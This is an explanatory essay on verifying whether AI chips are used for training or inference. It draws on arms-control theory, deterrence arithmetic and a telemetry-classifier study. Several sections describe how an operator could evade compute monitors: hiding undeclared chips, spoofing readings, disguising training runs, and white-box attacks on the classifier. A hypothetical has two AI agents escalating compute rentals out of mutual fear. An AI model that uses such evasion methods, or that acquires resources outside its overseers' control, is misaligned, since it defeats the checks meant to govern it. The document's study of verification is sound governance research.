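# Verifying how AI compute is used rather than how much is held

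## Why the amount of compute held does not show what it is for

Verifying compute use means checking what a party's AI chips are doing rather than how many it has. Compute is processing capacity for AI work. The operator is the state, company or AI agent that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks the operator's claims. The idea comes from arms control, where inspectors have long counted missiles and warheads because the number held is a fair guide to the danger. The number of AI chips is a much poorer guide because the same chips can do almost any kind of AI work.

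Counting AI chips is at least feasible. They are accelerators, processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models, and are usually data-centre GPUs. Operators wire thousands of them together into clusters. The research institute Epoch AI converts the many types of chip into one unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains this conversion, under which a million TPUv7 chips come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that five American cloud companies own more than 70 per cent of global capacity.

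A rival can estimate reasonably well how much compute exists in total and who owns it, but it is harder to tell what the chips are being used for.

### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in matrices. Training means changing those numbers. Inference means running the model to get answers, with the numbers fixed.

A large training run repeats the same step many times. Each step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model, multiplying by one matrix after another, to produce a prediction, typically of the next token (a word or a piece of one). The software scores the error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed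 slightly.

In a large run each worker, which is a chip or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and sees only its own share of the batch. Its gradient reflects only that share, so the workers have to exchange gradients. OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* describes the simplest scheme, in which the workers average their gradients and then each computes the same new weights. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into new weights, must update every copy before the next step can begin. By the time of *Automatic Cross-Replica Sharding of Weight Update in Data-Parallel Training* (2020), some runs in an industry speed contest had spread this procedure over more than 1,000 devices. The amount of data that has to move grows with the number of workers times the size of the model, which is why training clusters need fast links between chips.

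Inference needs only the forward pass. The chips process the user's prompt all at once, then generate the answer one token at a time, keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. Inference uses no gradients or optimiser, so copies of a model serving different users have no gradients to average.

The unit for all this work is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or one multiplication. In a forward pass each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token, and that is the whole cost of inference to a first approximation. The backward pass costs twice as much again, because it requires two matrix products where the forward pass had one. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, goes through the accounting for a single layer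 with n parameters:

- 2n FLOP for the forward computation;
- 2n FLOP for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which the earlier layers need in order to compute their own gradients;
- 2n FLOP for the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, which the optimiser needs.

For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N FLOP per token and inference about 2N. The optimiser's arithmetic adds little to the training figure because it runs once per batch rather than once per token.

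Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Training costs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To turn that into time, EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* equates the total with the number of chips, times the rate each one actually achieves, times the seconds the run lasts. Suppose a cluster of 20,000 accelerators in which each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The cluster as a whole performs 8 × 10¹⁸ per second and finishes the run in 750,000 seconds, a little under nine days. Now give the same cluster the finished model to serve. Each token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so at the same rate the chips would process 40 million tokens a second, or 30 trillion over the same nine days. (A real service would manage fewer, because generating text one token at a time leaves the chips waiting on memory.)

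The 6N and 2N figures are rules of thumb. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives them and shows where they fail. They leave out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its context. In training, attention takes more arithmetic than everything else combined once the context is longer than about eight times the model's internal width, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, N should count only the parameters applied to each token, which can be far fewer than the model's total.

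Someone who knows only the size of a cluster cannot tell how it is being used. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators could be training a new model every nine days, generating trillions of tokens with an old one, or sitting switched off.

### The security dilemma

That uncertainty matters more because holding a lot of compute can frighten others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the standard account of why defensive preparations frighten others, starts from the observation that many of the things a state does to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Private citizens mostly avoid this problem, since putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy threatened every other country with a coast to raid or a trade to cut off, whatever Britain's intentions. Good intentions also may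 not last, because leaders change their minds or lose office, and no government can bind its successors.

Jervis then identifies two variables that make the dilemma milder or worse. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. This balance affects how much a state in an arms race must spend to offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces, and whether a state in a crisis gains by striking first.

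The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell offensive holdings or behaviour from defensive ones. It depends on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. Jervis gives this variable more weight. He argues that an advantage for the defence only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures nearly eliminates it, because peaceful states can then recognise one another, get warning when a state starts buying offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

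| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and attack is the best protection. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists, but a gain in one side's security costs the other less. Most periods of history resemble this. |
| **Postures differ** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors, and there is warning. Jervis's example is hypothetical: missile submarines facing very effective submarine-hunting. | Doubly stable. Jervis thinks this would have described the years before 1914 if governments had understood the weapons they had. |

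The years before the First World War appear in two opposite corners of the table. Trenches and machine guns heavily favoured the defender, but governments believed that attackers had the advantage and acted on that belief. A rival's perception of a capability can therefore matter as much as the capability itself.

### Why compute looks the same either way

Jervis's clearest example of a defensive holding is the fort. If a state put nearly all its military effort into forts and immovable artillery, with only enough soldiers to garrison them, its neighbours would have little to fear, because forts cannot occupy anyone else's land. But he notes that forts can free an aggressor's troops for use elsewhere, and that Hitler built them too. Still, a fort's purpose is largely visible in its construction, and changing that purpose means building something else.

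A data centre cannot be moved, but its effects can reach far beyond its site because its work travels over networks and a trained model is a file that can be copied. Changing its use can require only loading different software. The same cluster, with the same number of chips, can train a new model one month and serve it to customers the next, search software for flaws, or stand idle as a reserve.

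Counting the chips in a data centre would not reveal a change in who uses them or for what, as a recent commercial deal illustrates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Anthropic arranged to use more than 300 megawatts of capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, so that it could raise the usage limits on its Claude models. The facility was originally built to power Elon Musk's rival company xAI, according to TPI Media Group. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Musk's explanation that training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2. Musk also reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity.

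The case also shows that chips are not perfectly interchangeable between jobs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reported that Colossus 1 combined several types of chip and that the mixture suited inference better than training xAI's Grok models. An observer who knew how a cluster's machines fit together could therefore judge some uses less likely. But a chip count leaves out that information, and the distinction between training and inference may not correspond at all to the one between offence and defence.

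Even a company's total compute use does not show how much went to research and development and how much to inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (which includes training) and inference in 2025, after giving research and development the larger share in 2024. Epoch based this estimate on reported figures for how the company used its chips, which a hardware inventory would not include.

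Offence and defence resemble each other most closely in software security. An AI agent looking for flaws reads code, guesses where an error might be and tests the guess. These steps are the same whether its operator means to patch the flaw or exploit it, and a careful defender may also write a working exploit to prove that the flaw is real. Differences appear later in the process. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that all the offensive agent systems it covered could carry out some actions on their own, compared with 85.7 per cent of the defensive ones, and that the offensive systems more often chained their actions into a complete attack. The survey attributes this partly to how much risk the operators will accept. The evidence that distinguishes offence from defence is therefore limited and lies in the permissions and behaviour of the software, and both could run on identical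 accelerators.

This puts compute in the upper row of Jervis's table, but which column it belongs in is disputed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders can give their AI agents whatever resources they like, while an intruder must work quietly on the victim's machines or risk detection. It does not conclude that defence will be easier, because the two sides' tasks are so different. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes the more pessimistic view that offensive uses are often easier to develop and deploy, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. If that is right, compute belongs in the worst of the table's four boxes.

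One objection to treating compute as indistinguishable is that offence and defence may be the wrong categories. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that it barely makes sense to ask whether a rival state's computing resources are offensive or defensive, because compute is such a general input. He would first ask whether the use is civilian or military, which he thinks is easier to establish, partly because battlefield systems need durability and reliability more than the fastest chips. Even on that test he rates the distinguishability of compute only "Low/Medium", though this is higher than his ratings for data and algorithms. His test is a sensible first step, but it does not show whether a military cluster is meant for offence, since the cluster could be there to protect the state's own networks.

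The other objection is that quantity is sometimes evidence in itself. Jervis accepts that where offensive and defensive postures look alike but defence has the advantage, unusually high arms spending is a warning sign, though it may only mean that the other side is frightened. In January 1939 Chamberlain argued that German forces were already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, so further arms could hardly be for defence. Making the same inference about compute would require some idea of how much compute defence needs, and ordinary commercial use makes the inference harder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, with around a billion users to serve. Such growth would look like mobilisation in an army. In an AI company, customer demand is an obvious innocent explanation, but an operator with worse motives could offer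 the same one.

### Two agents that only want protection

Jervis wrote about states, but his argument applies to any parties that can harm each other and cannot be sure of each other's purposes. For example, one AI agent might run a port and another a power grid, with neither wanting anything that belongs to the other. Each knows that hostile software could shut it down. The port agent rents 1,000 more accelerators to scan its own code and watch for intruders. The grid agent learns of the rental but not its purpose. The accelerators could just as well be probing the grid for weaknesses, and even if they are not, the port agent's owners could give it new instructions later. So the grid agent rents more accelerators to protect itself, which gives the port agent reason to worry.

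The outcome depends on how strongly each agent responds to the other. Suppose neither agent wants to attack, and each answers every accelerator the other adds with r of its own. If r is 0.5, the additions run 1,000, 500, 250 and so on, for a combined total of 2,000. This corresponds to Jervis's case where defence has the advantage, in which each reaction is smaller than the move that provoked it. If r is 1.2, the additions run 1,000, 1,200, 1,440 and keep growing until one agent runs out of money or chips.

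This argument is theoretical. It applies reasoning about governments to software and is not based on any observed contest between AI agents. Agents could be able to risk less trust than states, or more. Jervis thought states could risk some trust because they are hard to destroy. An agent that lives on one cluster may be much easier to destroy, so it could risk less, while an agent with secure backups elsewhere could risk more than any state. Human owners might also refuse to pay for the next thousand accelerators. The example still isolates what drives the spiral, which is that each agent can see how much compute the other holds but not what it is for.

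The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the allocation of compute to training or inference among the things outsiders could verify today or in the near future. It also cautions that meters fitted to existing hardware can record a chip's energy use and communication patterns but cannot confirm the content of the computation. Knowing that a rival's cluster is running inference would give the port and grid agents more information than a count does, but not enough for either to relax. Could a verifier learn from watching the chips whether their operator holds them to attack or to protect itself?

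## What evidence of use must establish before a rival can relax

Suppose the port agent lets the grid agent put monitors on its 1,000 rented accelerators, and the monitors record nothing but code-scanning. Before the grid agent can safely stop renting more accelerators of its own, several other things have to be true. Written out, the argument for monitoring has four premises:

1. **Coverage.** The monitors watch every chip that could do the harm the rival fears.
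2. **Detection.** Permitted and forbidden work produce different readings, even when the operator disguises one as the other.
3. **Fit.** The categories that the monitors can tell apart match the threat.
4. **Warning.** The rival learns of a change of use in time to respond.

If all four premises hold and the monitors have recorded only permitted work, the rival has no need to arm against that compute today. This standard is demanding because a rival that is 90 per cent sure of each premise, with unrelated doubts about each, can be only about 66 per cent sure of all four.

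### How each premise can fail

Monitoring fails if the dangerous work runs on chips it doesn't cover. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, study how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. One of their deliberately pessimistic assumptions is that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case small sites would need monitors too. They also point out that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so exempting these cards would make an agreement easier to carry out but leave a good deal of AI work outside it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds two other ways to evade monitoring, smuggling chips and renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

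When monitoring doesn't cover every chip, accurate readings can still lead to a wrong conclusion. If the port agent has another 500 accelerators that it never declared, the monitors on the first 1,000 will keep recording honest code-scanning while the other 500 probe the grid. The monitored chips also help the attack, because they do the defensive work and free the undeclared ones. Hidden chips can also become more useful for a forbidden task without growing in number. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for the task every year, a hidden stock one-eighth of the size needed today would be large enough in three years.

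Detection fails when the operator is good at spoofing, which means supplying false readings or disguising one workload as another. A detector that correctly sorts honest operators' workloads has passed a much easier test than sorting those of an operator who wants to fool it. Suppose the grid agent begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that the port agent is cheating. If an honest port agent gets a clean report 95 per cent of the time and a cheating one 40 per cent of the time, a clean report cuts the suspicion to just under 10 per cent. But if the cheat's disguise is good enough to get a clean report 95 per cent of the time too, the suspicion stays at 20 per cent, however many clean reports arrive.

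A monitor that reveals nothing new about how a country uses its compute gives a rival no reason to relax or to panic. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser discusses Jervis's remark that states unable to read a rival's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser calls this a logical mistake, since a state that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate, and assuming the worst can support needlessly provocative policies.

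Inferring a rival's plans from its weapons is an old problem in arms control. At the disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could still tell that some cases fell well to one side, even without a precise dividing line. Jervis, who recounts the exchange, mostly sides with Simon but treats anti-aircraft weapons as a difficult case. They look purely defensive because they have to wait for the other side's planes, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. An inspector who had correctly classed those weapons as air defence would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Egypt's plans.

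The grid agent could make the same mistake. Its monitors might correctly show that the port's accelerators are running inference, while the model doing the inference is looking for flaws in the grid's software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's list of things a verifier might check includes a narrower category, whether an AI system is being used in a particular field such as healthcare, finance or the military. Even that category doesn't distinguish military defence from military attack.

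Compute differs most from older weapons on the last premise, warning. Jervis expected peaceful states to get warning because an aggressor first has to acquire offensive weapons, which "almost always" takes a fair amount of time. An operator that already holds the chips can skip that stage. A monitor is useful to the rival only if the delay before it reports, plus the time the rival needs to respond, is shorter than the time the forbidden work needs to do its damage. If reports come weekly and the rival needs ten days to secure its power grid, an attack that takes nine days to prepare would succeed even if the monitor worked perfectly. Negotiators may lengthen the delay, because a lag between the activity and the checks protects secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect states to bargain over how long it should be.

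How much warning a rival needs also depends on how fragile it is. A more fragile rival has to act sooner on an ambiguous sign, as Jervis argued about states.

### When cheating does not pay

So far the premises have been treated as simply true or false, but detection is a matter of degree, and a monitor that misses some cheating may still deter it. Let B be the operator's gain from undetected cheating, P the penalty if the verifier catches it, k the cost of concealment and d the probability of detection. Count honest compliance as zero. A cheat pays k whatever happens, then gains B with probability 1 − d or suffers P with probability d. Its expected return is

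(1 − d)B − dP − k

and this is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

d > (B − k) / (B + P).

As an illustration, in arbitrary units, take B = 10, P = 20 and k = 3. The right-hand side is 7/30, so detection has to be more likely than about 0.23. A monitor that missed three cheats in four would be good enough. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Case (illustrative) | B | P | k | d must exceed |
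|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0.23 |
| Hiding costs nothing | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Hiding costs almost the whole gain | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Weak penalty | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Large prize | 100 | 20 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Decisive advantage | 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 0.98 |

A monitor need not be perfect if hiding forbidden work wastes compute. An operator that has to slow that work down, or bury it under decoy calculations, loses part of what it was cheating to get. A verifier can therefore reduce what cheaters gain by forcing them into more wasteful disguises, even if it catches no more of them.

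Repeated checks also help. Six independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of catching the cheat, give a 26 per cent chance overall, just above the 23 per cent required. But repeated checks are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that fools a monitor once will probably fool it again.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the threshold. If an honest operator also risks the penalty, with probability f, honesty is worth −fP instead of zero and the threshold becomes (B − k + fP)/(B + P). With f at 5 per cent, the threshold in the starting case rises from 0.23 to 0.27. The increase is small, but an honest operator also has reason to dislike a system that sometimes punishes it wrongly.

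The serious objection is that some people expect advanced AI to give its first owner a decisive advantage, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. As B grows, the required d approaches 1. To bring the threshold back to 0.23 with B at 1,000, the penalty would have to rise from 20 to about 3,300. It might not be possible to impose such a penalty, since an operator with a decisive advantage could refuse to accept it. Late detection would then deter nothing, so d has to mean the probability of detection while the rival can still act, which ties the inequality to the warning premise.

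People will disagree about how large B is, as they did with the hydrogen bomb. Jervis describes American opponents of a crash programme who thought their country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates expected almost certain catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two camps would have set very different standards for a monitor. Jervis also suggests ways to make B smaller. One is to make the potential victim harder to hurt, which is why some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. Another is to break a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal gains little. Operators could put their chips under agreement in batches, but this would not protect against an operator that waits until the last batch and then abandons the whole arrangement.

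### What good conduct says about intentions

An operator that accepts monitoring also sends a signal. In signalling theory, an act separates honest parties from dishonest ones if the dishonest would find it too costly to copy. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this cost must fall on a hypothetical dishonest sender, and that an honest one might bear none. Monitoring can come close to this ideal. An honest operator has nothing to conceal, so it never incurs k, and it incurs P only if there is a false alarm. An operator that intends to cheat faces both.

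In practice, reassuring a rival is risky for honest operators too. Yoder finds that the best-known ways for a state to do it, such as cutting its forces or signing arms-control agreements that favour the other side, also leave a peaceful state more exposed. Monitors can do the same by revealing secrets. Vaynman helped to develop a theory of arms control in which the main obstacle to agreement is that enough transparency to assure a rival may be too much for the monitored state's safety. A refusal to accept monitors is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions.

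An operator's acceptance of monitoring may be weak evidence of good intentions. Instead of cheating or refusing, an operator with hostile plans can accept the monitors, obey the rules and wait. If monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating, this is what it should do. Peaceful and hostile operators then behave alike, and the better the monitoring deters cheating, the less the rival can learn from a record of compliance about what the operator would do unmonitored.

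Yoder describes the same difficulty with rising powers. A weak state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while stronger states can still stop its rise, but less reason as it grows. In the early 2000s, American observers could see that China was mostly working within existing institutions, but some noted that a China with incompatible goals would have done the same. An AI operator whose stock of chips is growing quickly poses the same problem. Its current workload is evidence of its present conduct, but not of its intentions or future capability. That capability depends on how many chips it will hold and how fast it could switch them to forbidden work.

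Jervis acknowledged that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side will not later turn aggressive and build the means to act on it. He still thought inspection was worthwhile because it removes immediate worries and gives warning of later ones. A rival that is sure it will be warned in time has less need to know the other side's intentions.

Scholars disagree about whether a rival could ever know a state's intentions. Rosato (2015), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to them, and that competition will therefore remain the norm. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) replied to him in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* Intentions affect how the rival should respond. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser separates greedy states from insecure ones. The standard response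 to a greedy state is to deter it, but with an insecure state policymakers must also consider the security dilemma. Clean monitoring reports are equally consistent with an insecure operator and a patient greedy one.

Glaser pointed out in 1997 that a state that wants only security may still start a war if it is frightened enough. To escape the dilemma, its rival would have to know both that the state seeks only security and that it does not fear the rival. For the same reason, monitoring the port alone is not enough. The port agent might attack the grid out of fear of the grid's own unmonitored accelerators, so the grid agent has a selfish reason to open its chips to inspection as well.

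Governments might not respond to such evidence even if they had it. In *Realists as Idealists*, a review of a later book in which Glaser developed his theory, Mearsheimer (2011) complains that the theory is about how states ought to act and doesn't explain how they do act. If he is right, governments might keep arming even if a monitor made it rational to stop. The Cold War gives this worry some support. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, credits the rapid progress of arms control under Gorbachev more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to technical breakthroughs or clever ideas. Harack and colleagues, however, say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Both can be true, since the political change made the two sides willing to sign a treaty and the verification methods made it safe to do so.

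### Nuclear material and toxic chemicals

Existing treaties offer two models for deciding what counts as forbidden use. The first, used in nuclear safeguards, tracks quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, for states that have given up nuclear weapons. Under it, inspectors aim to detect in good time the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Each site keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and aims to detect a loss of that size within a month if the plutonium could quickly be made into a bomb.

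Because the wording covers unknown purposes, inspectors do not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. Material that nobody can account for is already a problem. A compute agreement could borrow this rule. An operator with 1,000 accelerators would have 24,000 chip-hours a day to explain, and if its declared work accounted for 23,000, the verifier could investigate the other 1,000 without first showing what they were used for.

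The analogy is imperfect because a chip-hour cannot be measured after it has passed, so the verifier needs a trustworthy record made at the time. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and an inspector who arrives late can still weigh it. Even accurate records of declared activity may not reveal undeclared activity. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret uranium-enrichment programme alongside its declared nuclear activities.

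Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal when held for treating drinking water but a chemical weapon when held for filling shells. Compute is similar in that its ordinary uses are innocent and far outnumber the dangerous ones. The convention also lets states make small amounts of chemical agents to work on protection against them, but it limits each state to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals. A compute agreement could treat defensive security research similarly, letting an operator write working exploits to test its own systems but limiting the compute it spends on them.

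But an inspector has to infer purpose largely from types and amounts. Chemical inspectors can draw on a long industrial record of what a water plant or a drug factory needs. To apply the same test to the port agent, a verifier would need a defensible figure for how much compute protecting a port takes, and would have to revise it whenever attackers acquired better models.

Neither treaty had to verify rules about computation. Harack and colleagues judge that AI agreements resembling earlier ones on sensitive technologies, such as civilian nuclear energy, are roughly as verifiable as those were. They think rules on what data centres may compute can't be verified today, but probably could be within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed more widely about whether verification hardware could work between states. The most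 optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

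## Telling training from inference with readings taken on the chip

The cheapest monitors for the port agent's accelerators are the sensors already inside them. A data-centre GPU measures its own power draw, temperature and memory use, mainly so that its owner can spot faults. These readings, called telemetry, contain no model weights, training data or prompts, so an operator reveals relatively little by sharing them. Workload classification means trying to infer from telemetry what type of computation the chip is performing.

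Readings taken on the chip should differ between training and inference. A training run repeats the same cycle thousands of times and keeps gradients and optimiser data in memory, while an inference load rises and falls with the number of requests.

### From readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier for Nvidia GPUs that works in five steps.

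1. **Read the counters.** Once a second, software records nine numbers from Nvidia's management library, NVML. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the host computer. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip.
2. **Cut the record into windows.** The windows last between 5 and 60 seconds. The main results use 30-second windows, with a new one starting every 15 seconds.
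3. **Compute features.** Each window becomes 166 numbers. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the mean and spread of each counter. Another 15 are autocorrelations, which measure how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier and so pick up regular cycles. The rest describe such things as how memory use grows and how often the chip sits idle.
4. **Classify the window.** The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, fitted to labelled examples. Together the trees give a probability that the window contains training.
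5. **Apply a threshold.** The verifier flags every window whose probability exceeds a chosen value. A regulator hunting for secret training would set it low and put up with more false alarms, while a cloud company worried about annoying customers would set it high.

The version meant for deployment uses two forests. The first uses all the features to separate machine learning from everything else. The second separates training from inference using only features of shape and timing. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the second forest because it might otherwise have memorised particular chips and models, and an operator could have fooled it by matching a typical level.

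Timing matters because a snapshot of the chip's activity is often ambiguous. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated the arithmetic intensity of each, which is the number of operations per byte moved from memory. More than a third (101) fell within the range for training. The first phase of inference, in which a language model processes the prompt, matched training almost exactly.

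### An earlier result on a different question

Workload classification predates this work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies check what type of work their largest customers run. As evidence that this was feasible, it cited the MIT Supercloud dataset, which holds technical readings from over 3,000 jobs run on AI accelerators. Classifiers fitted to that dataset had reached 95 per cent accuracy at telling apart AI jobs that used ten different model architectures, which is a different task from separating training from inference.

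Heim and colleagues also cautioned that the result might not carry over to commercial data centres. The researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware, so the data was probably tidier than real customers' work. An error rate of 5 per cent might also be too high if every false alarm led to a report to a regulator. Telling training from inference would become harder once customers tried to disguise their work.

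### How accurate the classifier was

Rahman and Tajdari studied disguised training directly, using 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised, and 352 were inference runs covering text, images and speech. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idling.

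Pooling all nine GPU models, the classifier was right about 98.2 per cent of windows. It caught 98.9 per cent of those containing training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the rest. The windows it had to judge came from runs it had not been fitted to. But the pool covered almost every run, including the disguised ones, so the classifier had usually met other examples of the same disguise. The 98.2 per cent therefore doesn't measure how well it copes with a new trick. (A later paper on external power probes, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, mistakenly reports it as the average for strategies held out of the training data. The correct average is 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when it includes attackers who know how the classifier works.)

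New hardware reduced the classifier's accuracy less than new disguises did. Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on a ninth, holding out each of the nine models in turn. It made no mistakes on eight of them and scored at least 99.4 per cent on the other. When they fitted it to a single consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50 per cent. A verifier would therefore need labelled recordings from a good variety of chips, though perhaps not from every model it monitors.

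### Five rounds against an evader

To test the classifier against a determined operator, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new ways of hiding training, then refitted the classifier with the new examples. They ended with 20 families of disguise. To measure how well the classifier handled unfamiliar disguises, they left out one family at a time, fitted the classifier to the others, and tested it on the missing family.

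| Round | Type of disguise | Detection by a classifier fitted only to honest work | Detection of an unseen disguise after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of disguises | 19–100% | 98–100% |
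| 4, several GPUs | Disguises spread across chips | 72–100% | at least 99.6% |
| 5 | White-box disguises, designed with knowledge of the classifier | not measured | 43–87% |

A classifier fitted only to honest work is nearly useless against some disguises (first column of results). Refitting helps a great deal, even against disguises it was not fitted to. Once it has been fitted to examples of a particular disguise, it detects that disguise every time.

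The averages of 95.2 and 92.2 per cent are less reassuring than they look, because they give each family equal weight, while an operator will pick the disguise most likely to work. The lowest figures therefore matter most, and these were 59 per cent for one family in the first round and 43 per cent for one in the last. If 43 per cent were the chance of catching a whole secret run in time, it would deter cheating in the starting case of the earlier table, where the threshold was 23 per cent, but not where cheating could bring a decisive advantage and the threshold was 98 per cent.

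The last round assumed a white-box attacker, one with access to the classifier's internals. The attacker's disguises evaded the fourth-round classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, as if a developer had infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. Operators could also get white-box access without theft. A government might refuse to be judged by a classifier it could not inspect, and an agreement that allowed inspection would give every operator that access.

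The experiment also gave the defender an advantage that a real verifier would lack. Because the same people played both sides, the classifier always received labelled examples of the disguises it had just failed to detect. A real verifier that misses a secret training run may never find out, and so would not know to add it to the classifier's examples. If an operator wants just one dangerous model, a single successful disguise may also be enough.

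The results were strongest for training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging because large models need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive traffic between the chips. But none of their nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier presumably detected that traffic through its effects on other readings. They tested at most eight GPUs, all in one machine, whereas the example cluster in the first section had 20,000. They expect training across many machines to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication. That seems likely, but a larger cluster also gives an operator more room to hide a small run among legitimate ones.

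Other gaps in the tests could matter just as much. The tests used only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, and the disguises were all written in PyTorch, a standard software framework, so they did not include lower-level changes to the chip's programs. The honest workloads did not include inference for many users at once, which is the main business of a commercial AI service, so the 3.06 per cent false-alarm rate could be quite different for such a service.

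The difference that the classifier relies on may also fade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference will be harder to tell apart if their computations converge. The paper treats convergence as a possibility rather than a measured trend, but there is some reason to expect it. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers before each update of its weights, so much of an undisguised training run already consists of inference.

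### Can an operator hide the extra energy?

Rahman and Tajdari suspect that energy will be the hardest evidence to hide. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so it should use about three times as much energy on the same tokens. They argue that an operator can move that energy around but can reduce it only by training less.

Total energy alone would not distinguish training from inference, because the operator decides how many tokens to train on. The accelerator from the first section sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With a 100-billion-parameter model, it could process 2,000 tokens a second in inference or train on about 667. Both workloads do the same amount of arithmetic per second, so their energy use could be very similar.

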